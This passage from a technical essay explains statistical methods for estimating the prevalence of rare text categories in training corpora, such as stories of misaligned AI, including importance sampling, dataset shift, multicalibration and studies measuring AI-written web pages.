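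To use the rule, the researcher also has to guess σ for each band before labelling. Shen and colleagues, adapting a method from earlier work on stratified prediction-powered inference, estimate it from the classifier's own confidence. This works if the scores are calibrated on the corpus. With the scores that the constructed classifier learned on a balanced set, 0.994 for flagged documents and 0.091 for unflagged ones, the rule would put only 21 of 14,000 labels in the flagged group. That split would require about 290,000 labels, three times as many as a random audit. Estimating σ from a small pilot sample in each band is safer.

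Shen and colleagues also make all their bands the same size, which is sensible for common categories. For a rare category, this puts the few flagged documents in a band with many others. If they divided the imaginary corpus into three equal bands and every member of the category fell in one of them, an audit would still need about 32,000 labels, because flagged documents would make up less than 2% of that band.

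### Sampling with unequal probabilities

With very narrow bands, each document effectively has its own probability of selection. Researchers call this importance sampling. They can choose documents with any probabilities, as long as they know them and none is zero, and then give each selected document a weight of one divided by its probability. If each draw selects document i with probability qᵢ, the estimate from n draws out of N documents is

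θ = (1/n) × sum of labelᵢ / (N·qᵢ)

A document that is twice as likely to enter the sample gets half the weight, so the estimate is right on average.

Selecting documents in proportion to their scores is exactly as precise as a random audit if the scores are calibrated. The variance is θ(1 − θ)/n whatever the classifier, because the uneven weights cancel the gain from finding more members. With 14,000 labels, selecting in proportion to the constructed classifier's calibrated scores would put about 12,600 labels on flagged documents and find about 1,900 members. The remaining 1,400 labels would go to unflagged documents, each representing 71,000 others.

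The best sampling probabilities are proportional to σ, which is close to the square root of the calibrated score when the score is low. In the imaginary corpus, a flagged document is about 1,500 times as likely to be a member as an unflagged one, but it should be only about 36 times as likely to be sampled.

Pushing the probabilities further can ruin the estimate. Suppose the researcher puts 99% of 14,000 labels on flagged documents and 140 on unflagged ones, so each labelled unflagged document represents 710,000. About 98.6% of the time, the labellers find no missed members, and the estimate is about 0.09% with a narrow interval. The rest of the time they find one, which adds 0.71 percentage points and raises the estimate to about 0.8%. These results average out to the correct 0.1%, but no single study would report an estimate close to that with an interval that reflects the uncertainty.

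### Pinterest's daily sample

The system that Dobi and colleagues use to measure what share of Pinterest's views goes to rule-breaking content has chosen its daily samples in this way for over a year. The sampling weight of an item is

w = Cᵛ·(sᵞ + ε)

where C is the number of views, s is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models, and ε is a small constant that keeps every item's chance above zero. Items without a score get the day's median. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and scores affect selection, and Pinterest uses 1 for both. To measure the share of tokens in a training corpus, a researcher could replace the views with each document's length.

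The system draws its sample in one pass through the day's log. It gives each item a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −log(U)/w, where w is the item's weight, and keeps the items with the smallest results. Items with larger weights tend to get smaller results, so they are more likely to be kept.

With both exponents at 1, the views cancel out of the estimate, and each sampled item has a weight proportional to 1/(s + ε). An item with a score of 0.9 has a weight of about 1.1, and one with a score of 0.05 has a weight of about 20. The estimated prevalence is the total weight of the violating items divided by the total weight of all sampled items. The risk score affects which items are sampled and how they are weighted, but not how they are labeled. The same sample also gives estimates by country, content age or part of the site, because the system stores each item's views by segment.

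Compared with sampling by views alone, the share of violating items in the sample rose 6.0-fold, 11.4-fold and 10.8-fold for three kinds of rule. Dobi and colleagues do not publish the absolute prevalences or how much narrower the production intervals became. We can't infer the narrowing from these increases, because finding more violating items does not by itself make an estimate more precise, as sampling in proportion to calibrated scores shows.

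Their simulation does measure interval widths. It has 300,000 invented items, 0.5% of them violating, and 10,000 labels per sample:

| Exponent γ | Violating share of the sample | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (views only) | 0.5% | about 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1 |
| 2 | – | about 0.85 |
| 4 | 20% | 2.9 |

The widths are relative to the width at γ = 1. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, which would otherwise take more than three times as many labels. At γ = 4, one sampled item in five was a violation, but a few items with very large weights dominated every estimate. The simulated scores are not calibrated (violating items average 0.8 and others 0.2), so an exponent of 1 tilts the sample only mildly. With calibrated scores, the best exponent would be about 0.5.

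Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest exponent that produces enough violating items. They also monitor the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It falls when a few weights dominate, and at γ = 4 it was about 1% of the actual sample. Because it measures only how uneven the weights are, it can understate an audit's precision. The two-group audit with 14,000 labels has an effective sample size of 11,700, but by the large-sample formula it is as precise as a random audit of 96,000.

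Another simulation made the risk scores worse but left the labels unchanged, as might happen when a safety model goes out of date. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true prevalence, but the interval widened by 27% with moderately degraded scores and by 63% with badly degraded ones. The effective sample size barely changed. The interval widened because the sample contained fewer violating items, so Pinterest's dashboards track that count too.

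## When error rates differ between the test set and the corpus

Labeling a random sample of the corpus itself gives an estimate that is right on average, even if the classifier gets worse. An estimate that relies on error rates from another collection may be wrong on average, because the classifier may make different mistakes on the corpus.

Some harmless text is easy to confuse with text about misaligned AI, such as science fiction, robotics news and guides to computer games. Suppose the constructed classifier wrongly flags 20% of this confusable text and 0.3% of all other text. If confusable text makes up 1% of a corpus, the overall false-positive rate is

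0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.3% = 0.497%

which is almost exactly the 0.5% assumed so far. A researcher measures this rate, then runs the classifier on a later crawl in which confusable text has grown to 3%. The prevalence is still 0.1%, and the classifier treats each kind of text as it did before. But the overall false-positive rate has risen to

0.03 × 20% + 0.97 × 0.3% = 0.891%

The classifier now flags 0.98% of the documents. With the old false-positive rate, the correction formula gives a prevalence of (0.980 − 0.497) / (90 − 0.497) ≈ 0.54%, more than five times the true value.

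Each extra percentage point of confusable text in the corpus adds about 0.22 percentage points to the estimate. Labelling more documents from the first crawl doesn't remove this error. With 600,000 labelled non-members from that crawl, the researcher would still report an interval of about 0.52% to 0.56%. If confusable text fell to 0.5% of the corpus, the estimate would be too low, at −0.01%.

Changes among members distort the estimate much less. If stories told in ordinary words, which the classifier catches less often, grew from 40% to 80% of members, sensitivity would fall from 90% to 81%, but the estimate would fall only from 0.1% to 0.09%.

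The researcher can't tell from the flags alone whether the prevalence has risen or confusable text has spread, but labeling 100 random flagged documents would be enough to distinguish the two. If the prevalence had risen to 0.54%, about half of the flagged documents would be members, compared with only 9% in the crawl with more confusable text.

### Three kinds of shift

González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, define the ways a corpus can differ from the labelled data. Let X stand for everything the classifier can observe about a document, and Y for whether the document belongs to the category. P(Y) is the prevalence, P(X) is the mix of documents, P(X | Y) is the mix within each class, and P(Y | X) is the chance that a document with given features belongs to the category.

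- **Prior probability shift:** P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. This happens if a developer trains on every document about misaligned AI three times and on everything else once.
- **Covariate shift:** P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. This happens if a new crawl takes in a large archive of science fiction, and readers would still label any given text as they did before.
- **Concept shift:** P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) both change, because the boundary of the category has moved. This happens if a researcher rewrites the labelling instructions so that papers warning about deceptive models now count.

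Under prior probability shift, the sensitivity and false-positive rate are the same in the corpus as in the test set, so adjusted classify and count works. Under covariate shift, a given document has the same chance of being a member, but the error rates can change because each class contains a different mix of documents. Under concept shift, the true prevalence can change while the classifier's flags stay the same. The researcher cannot detect this from the flags alone and needs new labels.

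The growth of confusable text is a covariate shift, which González and colleagues would call "pure" because the mix of documents changes while the prevalence doesn't. They also describe a local version, in which the mix changes within only one class. Marine biologists encounter it when they count groups of plankton species, because a group can grow when just one of its species multiplies. The equivalent for misaligned AI would be a surge in essays about AI risk with no change in the number of rogue-robot stories. If the researcher counted each subcategory separately, the change would be an ordinary prior probability shift.

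### Which methods cope with which shift

González and colleagues tested common methods on Amazon reviews of books and electronics. They trained a classifier on 5,000 reviews at a time and estimated the share of positive reviews in test sets of 500. To simulate prior probability shift, they varied that share from 2% to 98% in the training data and from 0% to 100% in the test sets, which gave 60,500 tests for each method. The table shows the average error in percentage points. Where the training and test shares differ, each figure averages the results for a rise and a fall in the share.

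| Method | Same share in training and test | 50 points apart | 80 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify and count | 3.5 | 16.7 | 35.5 |
| Adjusted classify and count | 2.6 | 8.8 | 8.5 |
| Average score | 11.1 | 16.1 | 35.2 |
| Adjusted average score | 1.7 | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| Mixture fitting (DyS) | 1.6 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Expectation-maximisation loop (SLD) | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.0 |

The expectation-maximisation loop did best, closely followed by mixture fitting and the adjusted average. The unadjusted average did badly even without a shift, probably because the researchers tuned every method to do well across all prevalences.

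Adjusted classify and count occasionally produced very large errors, all of them when one class made up only 2% of the training data, or 100 reviews. Among its 100 worst results, 46 had a denominator, Se − FPR, below 0.05, and 36 involved clipping. Anyone with few labelled members could have the same problem, since even 100 labelled stories about rogue AI would be a fairly large collection.

To test covariate shift, the researchers varied the mix of book and electronics reviews between the training and test data. They expected the average score to work best when the prevalence stays the same, because it relies only on each document's chance of being a member. That works only if the scores are still calibrated on the new mix, and a classifier that saw few electronics reviews in training may give them poor probabilities. Tasche has also shown that averaging scores requires every kind of document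 in the corpus to have had some chance of being in the labelled data.

They found that many methods that cope with prior probability shift don't necessarily cope with other kinds of shift, and that none of the methods coped with every kind they simulated. They know of no method designed for concept shift.

This agrees with the simulations by Wu and Resnick, in which each estimator was accurate only when its own assumption held. A researcher therefore has to work out what has changed between the test set and the corpus before choosing a method. Standard tests mostly simulate prior probability shift, so a method's good results on them are little help in working that out.

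### Calibration within every subgroup

The average score doesn't fully solve the confusable-text problem either. On the first crawl, flagged documents have a 15.3% chance of being members. Applying that probability to the later crawl gives an estimate of 0.16%, which is much closer to the true rate than 0.54% but still 60% too high. A flagged game guide and a flagged story about a rogue machine get the same score, although the guide is much less likely to be a member, so the shared score is too high when guides become more common.

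Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within every relevant group as well as overall. For each group and each score s, a fraction s of the documents in that group with that score must be of the rare kind. The groups can overlap, so one page might belong to "short", "Russian" and "science fiction" at once. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) attributes the idea to a 2018 paper by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers, with groups that correspond to the judges' known biases.

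A common way to achieve multicalibration is to find a group and a score band where scores are too high or too low on average, adjust those scores, and repeat until no large errors remain. The formal definition allows more error in smaller groups because they contribute less to the total. The tolerance therefore has to be very small if the category makes up only 0.1% of documents.

If two corpora differ only in how common each group is, the error of the average score in the new corpus is

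sum over groups of (group's share of the new corpus) × (average error within the group)

Multicalibration makes the average error zero in every group, so the sum is zero whatever the new shares are. This assumes that the groups don't overlap, but *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) contains a more general theorem for covariate shift. The usual alternative is to estimate how much more common each kind of document is in the new corpus and reweight the labelled data to match. Multicalibrated scores often do as well or better in the studies that paper cites, and a researcher can prepare them before knowing which corpus they will be used on.

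*Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper and colleagues, 2026) shows that methods that correct for fixed error rates fail under covariate shift, and that multicalibration is sufficient for an unbiased estimate. In a simulation, the bias of standard methods grew with the size of the shift, while that of the multicalibrated estimator stayed near zero. Multicalibration also substantially reduced bias in two tests on real data, one estimating the share of people in work in each US state from census survey data and the other classifying political texts from four countries with a language model.

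They warn that the calibration data should cover the key features that may differ between the target populations. The constructed example shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of groups. Suppose first that all the confusable text is game guides, none of which portrays AI as misaligned. Calibrating scores separately for guides would give a flagged guide zero probability of portraying AI as misaligned, and any other flagged document a probability of about 23%. The estimate for the later crawl would then be 0.098%, which is almost exactly right.

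Now suppose instead that the confusable text is harmless science fiction, and that all the members are science fiction too. Calibrating separately for science fiction would give an estimate of 0.24%, worse than the 0.16% from a single curve. This is because science fiction has tripled while the number of rogue-AI stories hasn't, so the share of members within the group has fallen. Multicalibration corrects for changes in the size of groups, but not for changes in the share of members within them. Correcting for that would require a finer grouping that separates harmless science fiction from the rest, which is nearly the original classification problem.

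Research on algorithmic fairness has the same difficulty when prevalence changes within groups. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports that scores calibrated to the training prevalence become biased when prevalence changes, and that the bias differs between groups if prevalence changes differently in each group.

All of this is harder when members are rare. A random sample of 10,000 documents from the imaginary corpus would contain about ten members. With those ten spread over dozens of groups, most groups would have none, so there would be no way to check the scores in those groups.

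### Counting AI-written pages with a control period

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to handle shifting error rates while estimating what share of web pages contain text that a language model wrote or edited. They used 71 snapshots, dated January 2019 to August 2026, from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

They drew 20,000 domains from each snapshot, oversampling heavily linked sites to compare them with obscure ones. They then picked pages at random within each domain and kept only those with at least 500 characters of main text, because detectors are unreliable on shorter pages. This left 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 domains.

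Open Pangram, a language model fine-tuned to recognise AI text, scored every page. A second detector, Binoculars, scored only pages with some English on them. It needs no training examples and instead measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models.

To measure false positives, the researchers used the 30 snapshots from before 2022 as a control period. Hardly any web text came from language models then, so they could treat almost every flag as false without reading the pages. As a check, they ran a commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 random control pages, of which Open Pangram had flagged 1,593. Pangram 4 flagged two, neither among the 1,593.

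The researchers had set Open Pangram's English threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on a benchmark of human writing. On English-only pages from the control period, the rate was 4.5%, and it varied with the kind of page:

| English-only pages from 2019 to 2021 | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
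| 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| Most heavily linked sites | 7.9% | 3.8% |

On pages with English and another language, Open Pangram's false-positive rate was 28.5%, compared with 2.8% for Binoculars. False positives also clustered within domains, which suggests that site templates caused them. A single false-positive rate from a benchmark would have been wrong for nearly every kind of page, and a change in the mix of languages alone could have looked like a change in AI use.

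The control period contains no AI text, so the researchers measured sensitivity on labelled collections. Open Pangram caught 72.5% of the fully AI-written English text in these collections but only 36% of the non-English AI text. The researchers left out a collection that overlapped with Open Pangram's training data, because including it would have raised the English figure to 89.9% and lowered the estimated prevalence by about a fifth.

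A Bayesian model combined all this. The researchers sorted pages into cells by language, length, domain type and how heavily linked the site was. The model gave each cell its own prevalence and let each detector's false-positive rate vary with the same features. The researchers then weighted each cell by its number of eligible pages in the whole snapshot, which corrected for the oversampling of popular sites.

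The estimated share rose from near zero before 2022 to 23.6% in August 2026 (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). It was 32.8% for English-only pages, compared with 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com domains and about 6% on .edu and .gov domains. Obscure sites had a share of 27.5%, compared with 11.6% for the most heavily linked ones.

### Corrected and uncorrected curves

Before language models were in wide use, the uncorrected share of sampled pages that Open Pangram flagged was well above the corrected estimate. In the check with Pangram 4, Open Pangram flagged 7.9% of control pages, whereas the corrected estimate for December 2021 is about 1.9%. Part of that gap arises because the raw count gives popular sites too much weight.

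With a false-positive rate of 4.5% and a sensitivity of 72%, false positives and missed documents cancel out on English-only pages when the true share is about 14%. Above that share, raw counts are too low, as recent ones would be. An uncorrected curve would rise only about two-thirds as fast as the true share.

Even the corrected estimate of 1.9% for December 2021 is probably too high. The model also estimates a share of up to 4.9% for one group of sites in 2019, which is hard to believe so long before ChatGPT. Some false positives must remain after the correction. An error of one or two percentage points hardly matters when the estimate is 24%, but it would be ten to twenty times the size of a category that makes up 0.1% of documents.

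The harder problem is that the control period ends in 2021. If human writing on the web has changed since then, the false-positive rate may have changed too, and no later snapshot is free of AI text to measure it on. Visokay and colleagues let the error rates shift once after the control period, by an amount that their prior assumptions limit. They also fitted 16 other versions of the model:

| Assumption about the period after 2021 | Estimated share in August 2026 |
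|---|---|
| One shift in error rates (15 versions, including the main one) | 22.3% to 24.2% |
| No shift in error rates | 27.7% |
| Error rates drift gradually (small pilot) | 9% to 22% |
| One shift in error rates, but no trend in prevalence | 5.2% |

The version without a trend fits the data very badly, because changes in the detectors then have to account for the whole rise in flags. The version without a shift also fits much worse than the main one. But the researchers could not tell from the data whether there was a single shift or a gradual drift, and the pilot's result depended on how fast they allowed the error rates to change. They therefore present the final level as conditional on a single shift. The published interval of 22.9% to 24.4% doesn't include this uncertainty.

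The benchmark sensitivities didn't transfer well either. Binoculars caught 34% to 73% of AI-involved texts in the labelled collections, but only 8% to 13% of the recent web pages that Open Pangram flagged. Binoculars therefore adds little, and the estimate depends heavily on Open Pangram, particularly for non-English pages, which Binoculars didn't score. The estimate for pages with no English ranged from 13.3% to 18.4% across the 15 versions.

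### Why Pew's figure is so much lower

Two months earlier, the Pew Research Center published a figure less than half as large, using the same archive and the same main detector. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran Open Pangram on about 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl and reported that 10% of a July 2026 sample showed significant signs of AI authorship. That figure is a raw positive rate, uncorrected for detector error.

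| | Visokay and colleagues | Bestvater and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Pages with at least 500 characters of main text, all languages | English-language pages |
| Measure | Corrected estimate | Share that one detector flags |
| Latest figure | 23.6% overall, 32.8% for English-only pages | 10% |
| Flags on .com pages before ChatGPT | 5.2% | About 1.1% |

Pew's 10% should be compared with the 32.8% for English-only pages, which makes the gap wider. Part of the gap comes from the minimum length, which excludes pages with too little text. Visokay and colleagues calculate that if those pages were included, the same detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all English-language captures. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's 10%, but the whole range is above 10%.

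The remaining gap probably comes in part from how the two teams used the detector. On .com pages from before ChatGPT, the detector flagged about five times as many pages in one study as in the other. Pew may have used a stricter threshold or prepared the text differently. The definitions also differ slightly. Pew looked for pages that AI had written or *substantially* edited, while the other team counted AI-edited pages without requiring the edits to be substantial.

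False positives are not the main reason for the gap. If Pew's false-positive rate is about 1%, as the older pages suggest, correcting for it lowers the estimate by only about one point. Missed AI pages could matter more. If the detector caught 72% of AI pages at Pew's setting, the corrected figure would be about 13%, and if it caught half, about 18%. Pew's essay does not report the detector's sensitivity, so the size of this correction is unknown.

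In Pew's essay, the detector flagged more than a third of the pages published after ChatGPT's release. The 10% figure is lower because the web still contains many older pages. A developer training on a whole crawl needs the share among all pages, while someone studying how people write today needs the share among new ones.

### Are there controls for misaligned-AI text?

The control period works because AI-written text has a start date. Stories about rogue AI are older than the web, so an early crawl can't serve as a control for them.

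A narrower category could have a start date. For example, no page portrayed ChatGPT as deceiving its users before ChatGPT existed, so every flag for such text in a 2021 crawl would be false. But a 2021 crawl also has no harmless text about ChatGPT, which a classifier would be most likely to confuse with the category. The measured false-positive rate would therefore be close to zero and almost useless for estimating the rate in later crawls. This is less of a problem for AI-written text, because the text most easily confused with it is human writing, which older crawls do contain.

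Researchers would therefore have to choose controls by source or genre, such as recipes, sports reports or court records. This involves two assumptions.

One requirement is that the control source contain almost no members of the rare class. A source with one rogue-AI story in 10,000 documents would add 0.009 percentage points to the measured false-positive rate, which is tolerable. This is fairly easy to check, because an expert can read the few documents in the source that the classifier flags.

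The other assumption is that the classifier errs as often on the control source as on the text that source represents. This is much harder to defend, because a source that is obviously free of rogue AI is also easy to classify. If the researcher measured the constructed classifier's false-positive rate only on recipes and similar text, the result would be 0.3% instead of 0.497%. The corrected estimate for the first corpus would then be 0.32%, three times the true prevalence.

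A better design would use the web study's cells, with controls for ordinary text, where they are plausible, and hand-labelled documents for the confusable genres, where the members are also likely to be. If the controls gave the exact false-positive rate on ordinary text, estimating the prevalence to within a fifth would take about 1,900 labelled non-members from the confusable genres, compared with about 600,000 from the whole corpus.

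That saving depends on assumptions that are difficult to check. If the true false-positive rate on ordinary text were 0.33% and the rate measured on the controls were 0.30%, the estimate would be too high by a third. The researcher also has to know what share of the corpus is confusable, because an error of 0.1 percentage points in that share changes the estimate by about a fifth. Estimating the share of science fiction, robotics news and game guides is also a prevalence problem, but an easier one, because these genres are more common and labellers recognise them more reliably.

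Controls by source can still help check whether a classifier has changed. A researcher could keep a fixed set of pages from ordinary and confusable genres and run the classifier on it with every new crawl. If a language-model provider updated the classifier, the flag rate on those pages would probably change. A fixed set can't show whether the web has gained more confusable text, so the researcher would still need to label some flagged documents from each new crawl.
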